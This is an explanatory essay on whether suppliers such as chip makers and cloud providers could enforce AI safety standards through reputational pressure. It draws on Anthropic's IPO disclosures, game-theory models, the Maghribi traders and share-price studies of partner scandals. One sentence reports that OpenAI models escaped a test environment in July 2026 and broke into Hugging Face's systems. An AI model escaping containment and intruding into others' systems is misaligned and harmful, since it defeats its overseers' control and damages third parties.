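# Reputational contagion in supply networks as an enforcement tool for AI safety standards

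## Who supplies whom in AI, and how one firm's misconduct harms another

Reputational contagion is the loss of trust or business that a firm suffers because of what a trading partner did. It can arise in any supply network, the web of firms that sell to, buy from, host or finance one another. AI developers are part of such a network. They buy or rent chips, rent space in data centers, sell through other firms' online stores and take payment by card. Any company that provides these goods or services could refuse to deal with them.

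Because of that dependence, AI safety standards might be enforced without relying on regulators alone. If a chip maker or a cloud company stood to lose customers for dealing with a reckless developer, it would have a reason to demand safe conduct and to drop developers that refused. Much of the evidence on whether the threat of lost business can make firms enforce standards on one another comes from banks, metal buyers and card networks, which have all faced roughly comparable pressure. The evidence from AI itself mostly concerns export controls on chips and illegal content, and only partly applies to safety.

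### From chip to user

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is a convenient example because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to disclose whom it depends on.

The supply chain for a model like Claude begins with chip design. Nvidia dominates chip design and AMD is its best-known rival, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. Most chip designers have no factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips under contract. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC needs lithography machines to print the circuits, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced kind. AI chips also need stacks of very fast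 memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors that its computing capacity depends on a handful of chip and memory makers, mainly in East Asia (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*).

Many finished chips then pass through chip distributors, the resellers and server makers between the chip designer and the final buyer. Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn are large distributors, but there are also many small ones, so a buyer refused by one reseller can try another.

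A compute provider rents out computing power for training or running models. The biggest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and smaller ones include CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale. A university lab can choose among dozens of providers. A leading developer has far less choice because few providers can supply as much power and as many chips as it needs. Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon, for example, covers up to five gigawatts of capacity.

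Developers come next in the supply chain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba all train large models, and many more companies adapt those models or build products on them. These companies can switch developers, but Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to move to another.

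Developers often reach users through a model host, a service that stores AI models for download or runs them for customers. Hugging Face is the best-known library of downloadable models. Claude is not downloadable, so customers use it through Anthropic or a cloud company's catalog, such as Amazon's Bedrock. Most phone users outside China get their apps from Apple's or Google's store, though they can usually reach the same chatbot through a web browser. Subscription payments often go through the Visa or Mastercard network.

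Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to measure how crowded the different parts of this network are. They searched the web month by month for business news about 36 model providers, used a language model to extract the ties between organizations from more than 13,000 documents, and worked out each company's share of all the ties in a given layer. Squaring those shares and adding them gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration:

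H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score. The 740 companies in chips and computing were as concentrated as about 18 equally connected ones, the 1,204 in models as about 28, and the 559 in data as about 38. Chips and computing is therefore the most concentrated layer by this measure, which fits the account above. The numbers are rough because they count publicly reported ties rather than sales, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. Their coverage is also densest around the large model providers where the search began, so it probably misses many small chip resellers.

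A gatekeeper is a firm that can prevent misconduct by withholding a good or service the wrongdoer needs. A bottleneck firm, such as TSMC or ASML, is the only firm, or one of very few, through which most of a supply network's trade must pass. A small reseller is not a bottleneck firm, but it may still be a gatekeeper for a buyer with no other supplier.

A bottleneck firm's refusal to supply is hard to get around, but the firm may know very little about what happens further down the supply chain. When Cen and colleagues ranked companies by how far upstream they are in the flow of goods and services, TSMC came first. It is several steps away from anyone who trains a model, let alone misuses one. Even companies much closer to the user can generally see and control only the part they manage. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example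 of a customer-service chatbot. One organization provides the model, another hosts it, a client's developers add safety filters and company knowledge, and the user's preferences shape it further. The companies that are hardest to replace therefore tend to be furthest from the conduct that a safety standard addresses. Large compute providers come nearest to having both advantages, because leading developers have few alternatives to them and deal with them directly.

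### One firm in several roles

In practice, the big companies hold several places in the supply chain at once, and Amazon's relationship with Anthropic shows how complicated this can get.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). An April filing had already valued its stake at roughly $74 billion, based on a company valuation well below the latest one, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon also supplies Anthropic, which has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, partly on chips that Amazon designed. Amazon resells Anthropic's models too. Cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar that came through their platforms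 in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate cited in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026). Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Claude.

As a shareholder, Amazon has less leverage over Anthropic than the size of its investment suggests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon has accepted a cap of 12 percent on its stake, and the share class that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reserves mainly for "strategic business partners" carries almost no voting rights. Amazon has more leverage as Anthropic's cloud provider and as a seller of its models, because it could seriously harm Anthropic by pulling back from those roles. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that relying on a few partners may create conflicts of interest and hurt its access to computing power. A cloud company that cut off a rival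 on safety grounds would also have to persuade people that safety was the real reason.

Similar ties run through the rest of the industry. Cen and colleagues found reports of an investment tie between Microsoft and OpenAI in each of 48 months. Nvidia has invested in xAI, which trains its models on Nvidia chips. ASML took a stake of about 11 percent in Mistral. The chip designer Broadcom helps finance Anthropic's chip rent through notes worth $42 billion. When a customer gets into trouble, a supplier with such ties risks its investment or financing as well as its sales.

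### How a partner's misconduct costs a firm

Suppose a developer promises to test its new model for dangerous abilities, skips the tests and releases the model anyway. Criminals then use it to break into hospital networks. A compute provider had rented machines to the developer and was reselling the model. How might this harm the provider?

People might blame the cloud provider. A bank that never used the model could move its records to another cloud because it no longer trusts the provider's judgment. Engineers could turn down job offers, and a pension fund could sell its shares. Customers, job seekers and investors do seem to respond to reputation. *Reputation as insurance* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants considered a company that raised the price of its hand sanitizer during a surge in demand. Those who had learned that the company had a good reputation were more willing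 to buy from it, work for it and invest in it than those who had read a neutral description. But the experiment recorded only intentions, and it concerned a company's own behavior, so it did not test whether blame passes from one company to another.

The clothing trade is a familiar example of how one firm's misconduct can harm another. *Computer-Suported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (2015) describes a stylized case, based on real ones, of a twelve-year-old textile worker whose employer keeps her locked in a Bangladeshi factory. Her employer bears little of the risk, since it can replace her at the same wage. The risk to reputation falls on the international fashion brand that subcontracted the factory, which is the firm shoppers have heard of. The more remote the factory is from the brand, the harder it is for the brand to foresee the problem. If AI works the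 same way, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have a good deal to lose from a partner's misconduct, while an obscure chip reseller has almost nothing to lose.

The provider might also face legal exposure, meaning that a court or regulator holds it responsible for its own part. Export law already works this way for chips, since an American seller breaks the law itself if it knowingly ships them to a buyer who will pass them to a prohibited one. A firm can face legal exposure even if nobody thinks less of it, but someone must establish who was responsible, which is hard in a network with so many contributors. Hopkins and colleagues list dispersed responsibility among the ways AI supply chains themselves produce harm.

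Finally, the provider might lose orders because the developer shrinks. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of which it must pay however little its customers use. Its own customers have made no comparable commitment. Businesses that pay according to use supplied about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. A scandal that drove those customers away would leave Anthropic short of money for its bills, and Amazon would lose business even if nobody held it at fault. The prospect of such a loss can help or hinder enforcement, because a provider that expects $110 billion from a developer has a strong reason to want it to behave well, but also a reason to keep quiet about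 any misconduct.

Strictly speaking, only the blame is reputational contagion. Enforcement schemes usually add legal exposure to it, so a bank with a suspect client risks both bad publicity and a fine. The harms are also hard to separate afterwards. If the provider's share price fell on the day of the hospital attacks, investors might be reacting to the damage to its reputation, the lawsuits it would face or the orders it would lose.

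One firm can also harm another directly. According to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The harm to Hugging Face did not depend on anyone thinking worse of it.

### What counts as an AI safety standard

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement for how an AI system is tested, secured, released or monitored. In late 2026, these requirements come from several sources.

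Many leading developers have written safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, and what safeguards they will put in place if they find them. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, and one chapter deals with severe risks from the most capable models. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state. AI companies have also signed voluntary accords, including one at the White House in September 2026 that brings in outside auditors. Any supplier can also write requirements into its contracts, as compute providers already do when their terms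 of service forbid certain uses.

Apart from those contracts, nearly all of these standards place their duties on the developer. If a developer breaches its own safety framework, a memory maker or cloud company that does business with it has generally not broken the framework, the European code or the California law. Suppliers therefore face much less legal risk over safety than over export controls or illegal content, and most of the pressure on them would have to come from blame or from contract terms they chose to write. They would also need a way to learn of a breach. A compute provider can tell how much capacity a developer is renting, but it cannot infer from that whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised.

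## When a firm gains by dropping an unsafe partner

A company that suspects a trading partner of unsafe conduct has to weigh a loss that may never come against income it already has. In the simplest version of that decision, it drops the partner when

p × L × s > π + R

Here p is the chance that the misconduct comes to light in a given year, L is the total loss to the companies involved if it does, and s is the share of that loss that the deciding company bears. The yearly profit from the relationship is π, and R is the cost of replacing it.

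Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip distributor earns $50 million a year from a buyer whose misconduct has a 5 percent chance of being exposed each year. Exposure would cost the companies involved $2 billion, of which the distributor would bear 20 percent, or $400 million. Its expected loss is therefore $20 million a year, less than the $50 million it earns, so it keeps the buyer. It would gain by dropping the buyer only if the annual chance of exposure exceeded 12.5 percent, the point at which the expected loss equals the earnings.

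The other companies would prefer the distributor to drop the buyer much sooner. Their losses and the distributor's together come to an expected $100 million a year, twice what the distributor earns from the buyer. The group would be better off without the buyer whenever the chance of misconduct is above 2.5 percent. Between 2.5 and 12.5 percent, the distributor still profits from keeping the buyer, but the other companies would bear most of the losses from any misconduct. The $2 billion in losses excludes harm to the public, including patients in a hospital that criminals have hacked.

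The threshold depends heavily on the distributor's circumstances. A small reseller with $30 million in assets cannot lose more than $30 million, so it would keep a $50 million customer even if exposure were certain. When chips are scarce, a distributor can sell the same chips to another buyer for nearly the same money. If dropping the unsafe buyer costs it only $5 million in profit, it should do so once the chance of exposure reaches 1.25 percent.

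Dropping a partner also helps a company only with losses it can still avoid. If customers will blame the distributor for chips it shipped last year, refusing to ship more does little to help it, and a public break may draw attention to the earlier sales. Investigating a partner can also be risky, because a distributor that finds misconduct and keeps selling will probably get more blame than one that never investigated.

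The partner has its own calculation to make. It behaves when

g < q × V

where g is its gain from misconduct, q is the chance that suppliers cut it off and V is the value of what it would then lose. Say a developer could gain $100 million by releasing a model without the safety tests it promised, and would lose $1 billion if it had no computing power. There is a 20 percent chance that its compute provider finds out, and a 90 percent chance that the provider then refuses to serve it. The chance of a cut-off is therefore 18 percent and the expected loss is $180 million, so the developer runs the tests.

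### When the partner can go elsewhere

That developer had only one possible provider. If it could use any of five, and each would refuse with a probability of 0.9 regardless of what the others did, the chance that all five refuse is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

With five providers, at least one would still take the developer's business 41 percent of the time. The expected loss from skipping the tests falls to $118 million, barely enough to deter the developer. With ten providers, all ten refuse only 35 percent of the time and the expected loss is $70 million, so the developer skips the tests, even though each provider is as strict as before. For all five providers to refuse 90 percent of the time again, each would have to refuse about 98 percent of the time.

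In practice, refusals are correlated. Providers that read the same news report or consult the same official list will tend to refuse together, which makes a cut-off more likely. But a buyer with only one supplier left will pay more, and a supplier whose profit doubles from $50 million to $100 million should be willing to accept a 25 percent chance of exposure, up from 12.5 percent.

The calculation also assumes that one willing supplier is enough. This is realistic for a buyer who wants a few hundred chips from a reseller, but much less so for a leading developer, which could be badly hurt if the largest compute providers refused to supply it, even if several smaller ones stayed willing.

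### How groups of traders punish cheats

Suppliers could do better by acting as a group. Economists have studied how groups punish cheats without a court, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat. When the same two players meet repeatedly, the prospect of losing future cooperation can keep them honest. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to each player per round, cheating a cooperative partner is worth 1 + g once, and after that neither earns anything. A player who values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now should cooperate when

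δ / (1 − δ) ≥ g

The left side is the value of all the later rounds that a cheat gives up. A player with a δ of 0.9 would give up 9, so only a very large one-time gain would make cheating worthwhile.

Cheating is harder to deter when partners keep changing, since a cheat can move on to somebody new. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proved that a community can still sustain cooperation, even when its members know only what has happened to them personally. Each player cooperates until cheated, then cheats everyone they meet. Those people start cheating too, and eventually the cheating reaches the player who began it. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that players need not be extremely patient for this to work and that cooperation can survive a small number of mistakes. However, a few players who cheat no matter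 what can be enough to make cooperation break down.

Suppliers are unlikely to behave like this. A cloud company that one developer has deceived would not start cheating its honest customers. More importantly, the victim in these games always knows about the cheating. A developer that skips its safety tests harms strangers, but it may still pay its cloud bill on time, leaving the provider with no complaint from its own dealings with the developer.

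Another of Kandori's results is closer to what suppliers could do. If every member of a community carries a label that reflects its past conduct, such as a reputation or a license, the members can sustain any arrangement that benefits all of them by checking labels and shunning those with bad ones. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* associates exclusion with small groups whose members can accurately observe one another's behavior, and punishment that spreads with large groups that know less.

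The most famous historical case of shunning concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them and lie about the price. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders dealt with this by forming a coalition whose members hired only one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

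Greif also explained why merchants would join a boycott over somebody else's loss. An agent whom most merchants refuse to hire has less future work to lose by cheating, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest, and it is cheaper to hire someone else. This reasoning does not carry over easily to AI, because a compute provider has no similar reason to avoid a developer that broke a safety promise unless it thinks the developer is also likely to cheat its suppliers.

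Historians have disputed whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, found that none of Greif's examples demonstrated that it did. They pointed out that the traders had business associates outside the group and used both Jewish and Muslim courts, and that the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They also stressed that a group boycott requires news of cheating to reach every member quickly and accurately.

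Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that the question was whether courts kept distant agents honest, since nobody had denied that the traders used them. He added that the sources Edwards and Ogilvie cited mentioned only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and no actual dispute in a Muslim one. Greif thought that courts and reputation worked together, partly because a court case made cheating public. The published version of Edwards and Ogilvie's *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* accepts that some traders had a web of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements, but still rejects the coalition. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, also concluded that the group's view of a trader mattered, though in a rather different way from the one Greif proposed.

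One of the disputed cases involves Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained in a letter that his correspondent was ashamed to receive mail from him. He eventually cleared his name, but according to evidence Greif quotes, he had little success keeping associates or finding new ones. If that is right, the traders' reputation system could do lasting damage to someone who had been cleared.

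A boycott may work without everyone joining. Goold (2017), in *HLS Private Law Workshop; Lisa Bernstein, Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (Again)*, summarizes a draft by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, which argues that bad news only had to reach the people a particular agent relied on. Letters and well-connected merchants carried such news between cities. Outsiders who cheated a Maghribi trader could also suffer, because they still needed to do business with the others. The surviving letters probably make the system look more effective than it was, since most of them went to two very influential merchants in Fustat whom few agents would have dared to cheat.

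Bernstein's better-known work, from 1992, is about diamond dealers in New York, who usually settled disputes privately before arbitrators at their own trading club. If a dealer refused to pay what the arbitrators awarded, the club publicized this and told diamond exchanges in other countries, which could ruin the dealer. The dealers mostly did without state courts, but the club's arbitration worked much like one, so other dealers did not have to work out who was right before they refused to trade.

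For AI safety, the diamond club is probably the more useful comparison. The largest compute providers are few and could easily share news about a developer. But they would first need somebody they trusted to determine whether the developer had broken a safety standard.

### Kraakman's conditions for using gatekeepers

If suppliers have too little reason to act, the law can give them one. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when it makes sense to hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented, as when an accountant fails to stop a client's fraud. Kraakman named four conditions, and AI firms meet some better than others.

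The misconduct must be serious, and the penalties that can realistically be imposed on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter it. Some AI misconduct probably meets both conditions. A developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and an anonymous group that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model may never be penalized. The case is weaker for ordinary failures by large developers, which have money, are easy to find and have a lot to lose in court.

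Gatekeepers must also lack sufficient reason of their own to intervene, or liability would be unnecessary. The distributor in the example above lacks such a reason, and a compute provider with a very large contract to protect arguably does too. If reputational contagion were strong enough to make suppliers intervene on their own, Kraakman's argument for making them liable would largely disappear.

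AI suppliers have the most trouble meeting the condition that gatekeepers can and will prevent misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could turn to. A large compute provider could stop a leading developer from training its next model, while a small reseller can stop very little. Nvidia's market position would make its refusal hard to get around, but the company cannot take back chips it has already sold. A model host can remove a model from its library, though people who have already downloaded it still have their copies.

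Whether a firm is willing to enforce safety standards is a separate problem. Gilson (1990) asked whether lawyers would want to act as gatekeepers against abusive lawsuits and whether their clients would let them. A developer can similarly choose a compute provider that asks few questions, or it could build its own data centers to avoid relying on an outside provider.

Finally, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. A bank or chip seller can at least look up who owns a customer. Skipped safety tests are much harder to detect from outside. Asking for an independent auditor's report would cost the provider little, but it would then rely on the auditor to detect the misconduct. On the whole, AI suppliers are better placed to act on someone else's finding than to discover a breach themselves.

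### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

Cutting off a partner is the most drastic way for one firm to influence another, but a firm can also influence a supplier by paying more for a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this might work between an AI developer and the businesses that use its model. Unlike most of the evidence on export controls, the paper is about safety itself, but it covers everyday failures rather than disasters.

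Imagine several travel agencies that compete for customers and all use the same developer's chatbot. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation or gets it fined. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately, each agency decides how much extra safety training to do, and finally they compete for customers. Tsoy writes an agency's cost per sale as

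c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the developer uses, including a baseline, and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for an agency's particular work. b reflects how expensive the avoidable accidents are, β reflects how quickly more data reduces them, and a reflects the costs that remain no matter how much training anyone does.

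Tsoy assumes that the agencies bear all the accident costs. The developer is not liable and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, so it cares about safety only because it can charge a higher fee for a safer AI. The model is therefore a poor test of reputational contagion from a developer to its suppliers, though it does show how damage to a customer's reputation can affect the developer through that fee. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, treats the agencies as identical, and assumes that the AI never gives one of them enough of an advantage to drive out the rest.

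Under these assumptions, each agency has a target level of safety and adds to the developer's training until it reaches that target. The agencies generally aim for more safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

The developer may spend too little on safety training. The training helps every agency, but the developer pays for it before negotiating, and each agency then pays the developer for only part of the benefit. The agencies would together pay more for a safer model, but they negotiate separately and have no way to do so. For example, suppose the developer sells subscriptions and captures half of the gain from each deal, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer uses only a quarter of the safety data that would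 be best for the industry's profits. The finished chatbots are no less safe in this case, since the agencies make up the difference, but the agencies pay more because each of them repeats work that the developer could have done once for everyone.

A minimum standard for the finished chatbot has no effect if it is below the agencies' own target. A higher standard makes the chatbots safer, and the developer spends at least as much as before. A minimum standard for the developer's model always makes the developer do at least the required amount, but the agencies respond by doing less. The finished chatbots become safer only if the developer's training alone now takes them past the agencies' target. If either standard is too strict, the agencies may stop using the AI or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy's results all assume that the standards are perfectly enforced.

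Tsoy also finds that if a regulator only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, safety spending does not change, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost. This matters for the share s in the first inequality. If a law assigns 20 percent of a loss to a supplier, the supplier can pass some of it on through its prices or contracts.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in medicine. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies split the revenue in proportions they agree beforehand. In this model, a weak minimum standard imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe.

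The figures below follow from the equations in their basic model, assuming that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, the companies split that revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Required safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
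| Final product at least 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer's system at least 0.75, final product at least 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Without regulation, the companies reach a safety level of 1.0. If a rule requires only 0.8, the developer knows that the specialist must reach that level even if the developer contributes nothing, so the developer stops spending on safety and makes more money. The specialist earns much less but stays because it still makes a small profit. When the regulator sets suitable requirements for both companies, each can count on the other to do its part, and both earn more than they did without any rule. Laufer and colleagues also simulated a developer with three specialists, and a standard for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields.

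Tsoy did not find this backfiring effect. According to Tsoy, it arises because Laufer and colleagues use a simplified cost function and do not directly model competition among specialists or how firms bargain. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after doing its safety training, so an agency that has to do more of the work will pay less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares in advance, so the developer can leave work to the specialist without losing any of its share. A long-term resale agreement with a fixed commission looks more like Laufer and colleagues' model.

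Neither model includes a chip maker or compute provider, and no one in either model punishes a partner by refusing to deal with it. But suppliers that write safety requirements into their contracts could run into the same problem as regulators. If a cloud company demanded safety checks from the small businesses building applications on its platform but asked nothing of the developer whose model they all used, that developer might have a reason to do less safety work.

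## How much damage spreads to suppliers and customers

Whether a company gains by dropping an unsafe partner depends partly on how much it would lose if the partner's misconduct came to light. Researchers have often tried to measure that loss with event studies of share prices. An event study estimates how a company's shares would normally have moved on a given day, usually from how they tracked the wider market in earlier months, and subtracts that from the actual movement. The difference, called the abnormal return, estimates how much the news changed the value of the shares.

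Most of the studies below cover bribery, accounting fraud, pollution or the mistreatment of workers, and none covers AI. The closest case to a violation of an AI safety standard is a recall of defective cars.

### Share prices after a partner's misconduct

*Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) found that suppliers' shares did 0.40 percent worse than expected on the day a carmaker announced a large recall. The study covered 27 recalls of at least a million vehicles each, which 11 carmakers announced between 2010 and 2016. It matched these to 46 parts suppliers listed on American stock exchanges, for a total of 896 pairs of a recalling carmaker and a supplier. It excluded recalls that regulators or the press had blamed on a supplier's part, such as Takata's airbags.

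This is a small loss. The figures in the paper imply that an average supplier was worth about $2 billion, so a recall cost its shareholders roughly $8 million. A parts maker seems unlikely to give up a carmaker's business to avoid that. The estimate is also uncertain, because the average fall over the three days around the announcement was too small to distinguish from chance. But a supplier can expect about three large recalls a year among its customers, so investors may already have allowed for some of the cost.

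Suppliers that had voluntarily told investors about their customers in the previous year did better, by about 0.9 percentage points over three days in the simplest estimate. But each extra percentage point of revenue that a supplier got from the recalling carmaker was associated with a further fall of about 0.04 points. The two effects cancel out at about 21 percent of revenue, and Pupovac and colleagues conclude that suppliers more dependent than that are better off not disclosing their customers. If the same is true in AI, the companies most exposed to a particular developer have the most reason to hide the relationship, and outsiders cannot blame them for it if they don't know about it.

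Recalls linked to injuries or deaths did not cost suppliers significantly more than other recalls. Bigger recalls did cost them more, while software recalls, which a carmaker can often fix over the internet, cost them less. This pattern looks more like investors worrying about lost orders than blaming the supplier, so it may not be reputational contagion.

Blame is a more plausible explanation for the results of a study of bribery in China. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *The spillover effects of supply chain corruption practices on stock returns*, used court records to identify 117 cases between 2014 and 2021 in which a listed company's staff had paid or taken bribes over supply contracts. In one, a purchasing manager at Huawei took 1.16 million yuan to put a software company on Huawei's list of suppliers. For the cases from 2018 onward, the researchers found 304 listed trading partners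 that had no part in the bribery. They added up each partner's abnormal returns on five dates, from the suspect's detention to the publication of the verdict.

Innocent suppliers of a corrupt buyer lost 1.08 percent, and innocent buyers from a corrupt supplier lost 2.18 percent. Wang and colleagues argue that investors suspect the partners of undiscovered bribery, and that they are harder on buyers because buyers usually have more power in the relationship and are better known to the public. Other companies in the same industry did not lose significantly, which suggests that the damage spread through trading ties.

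The gap between buyers' and suppliers' losses is uncertain, since the sample included only 40 innocent buyers and the difference was significant at just the 10 percent level. It is also unclear how many investors knew about a detention or an arrest on the day it happened. If the gap is real, it is discouraging for enforcing AI safety standards this way, because compute providers and chip makers are suppliers, and suppliers lost less. But these companies are much better known than most suppliers and may attract more of the blame.

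Some suppliers and customers lose almost nothing when a partner's reputation suffers. *Effect of Corporate Allegations* (Nishad, 2025), a conference paper, examined the aftermath of a critical research report about a multinational conglomerate. The conglomerate's shares fell sharply, but those of its direct suppliers and customers were largely unaffected, probably because they had other lines of business and limited exposure to the conglomerate. One case cannot establish much, but this description of the partners fits Amazon or Microsoft better than it fits a maker of car parts.

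### Suppliers whose customers committed fraud

*The Dark Side of Stakeholder Influence* (Banerjee, Dasgupta and Shi, 2021) followed 477 suppliers of 77 American companies whose financial fraud became public. The fraudulent companies lost about 10 percent of their market value. Their suppliers lost 0.56 percent on the day of the news and 1.79 percent over eleven days.

One of the fraudulent customers was Raytheon, a defense contractor that had exaggerated its aircraft sales. Banerjee and colleagues date the revelation to September 16, 1999, when Raytheon warned that its earnings would be disappointing and its shares fell 12 percent. An event study cannot show whether a supplier's shareholders sold that day because of blame, legal risk or lost orders.

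The suppliers' sales to the fraudulent customer shrank for about three years, but the suppliers found new customers. They went on to have faster sales growth and a higher market value relative to their assets than similar companies in the same industries. Their failure rate was slightly higher than that of the comparison group in the first three years, but lower over ten years, at 8.17 percent against 12 percent.

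Banerjee and colleagues think the suppliers had been too eager to please a big customer. Managers who feared losing the account had spent their research budgets on improvements only this customer wanted. After the scandal, the suppliers patented less but explored newer areas, which helped them sell to others.

This suggests that managers deciding whether to drop an unsafe partner may overestimate the long-term cost of losing a major customer. A customer's disgrace may also do a supplier little lasting damage. However, these suppliers did not choose to lose their customer, and the changes in research were strongest among the smallest third of them. The study is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to Amazon if it cut off Anthropic.

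### Importers that buy less after a scandal

Suppliers and customers can enforce a standard only if they act on their losses. *ESG Shocks in Global Supply Chains* (Bisetti, She and Žaldokas, 2023) uses American customs records of sea freight to test whether importers bought less from foreign suppliers after news of pollution, forced labor, unsafe workplaces and similar incidents. The importers' shares fell by only 0.10 percent over the three days around such news, but over the next three years the importers bought 29.9 percent fewer containers from the supplier, relative to trade with suppliers that had no incident.

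The estimate changed considerably between versions. The May 2023 draft of *ESG Shocks in Global Supply Chains* put the fall at 11.1 percent, while Bisetti and She's journal article of the same title puts it at 31.8 percent. The estimated increase in the chance that an importer left altogether changed less, from 4.2 percentage points in the May draft to 4.3 in the November one. That was an increase of about half, which implies that the chance rose from roughly 9 to 13 percent. Most importers kept buying from the supplier, though often in smaller amounts.

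Bisetti and colleagues also came closer than the event studies to separating blame from ordinary business risk, because they compared importers that bought from the same supplier. Importers listed on the stock market cut their purchases by about 20 percentage points more than private ones, and the cuts were larger among companies whose shareholders cared about environmental and social issues. If importers had only feared late deliveries or poor quality, they should all have reacted in much the same way.

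Shoppers seem to have put less pressure on the importers than shareholders did. American stores sold fewer of the importers' products after an incident, but prices rose, whereas a boycott should have lowered them. The largest compute providers are all listed companies, so their shareholders could put similar pressure on them over AI safety if enough shareholders cared about it.

Companies were less willing to act when doing so was expensive. Importers cut back more when other suppliers made similar goods. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bermejo, Ghofrani and Villegas-Sanchez, 2025) likewise found that companies often kept suppliers of specialized inputs despite bad publicity but tended to drop suppliers of generic ones. Dropping a supplier after a scandal raised a customer's operating costs by 4.4 percent. An AI developer would presumably find it even harder to drop Nvidia or TSMC.

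The collapse of Rana Plaza, a building of clothing factories near Dhaka, Bangladesh, shows how narrowly a scandal can affect trade. It killed more than 1,100 people in April 2013, and activists quickly named brands that had bought clothes from the factories. Koenig and Poncet (2019), in *Reputation and (un)fair trade*, compared the named French retailers' monthly imports from Bangladesh and from other countries with those of other French clothing importers, before and after the collapse.

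The named retailers bought less from Bangladesh than otherwise expected, though they were not noticeably more likely to stop buying there. Retailers that activists had not linked to the factories showed no such decline, even if they became associated with the disaster by later signing a safety agreement. France's total clothing imports from Bangladesh kept rising. Earlier research cited by Koenig and Poncet found that the damage to share prices was brief.

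The named retailers did not buy less overall either, according to Koenig and Poncet's *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices* (2022), the published version. They bought more from countries closer to France, including Portugal, Morocco and Turkey. Paris School of Economics' *The effect of the Rana Plaza collapse on multinational firms' imports* (2021), a summary of the research, attributes the change to brands protecting their reputations and describes a consumer boycott as unlikely.

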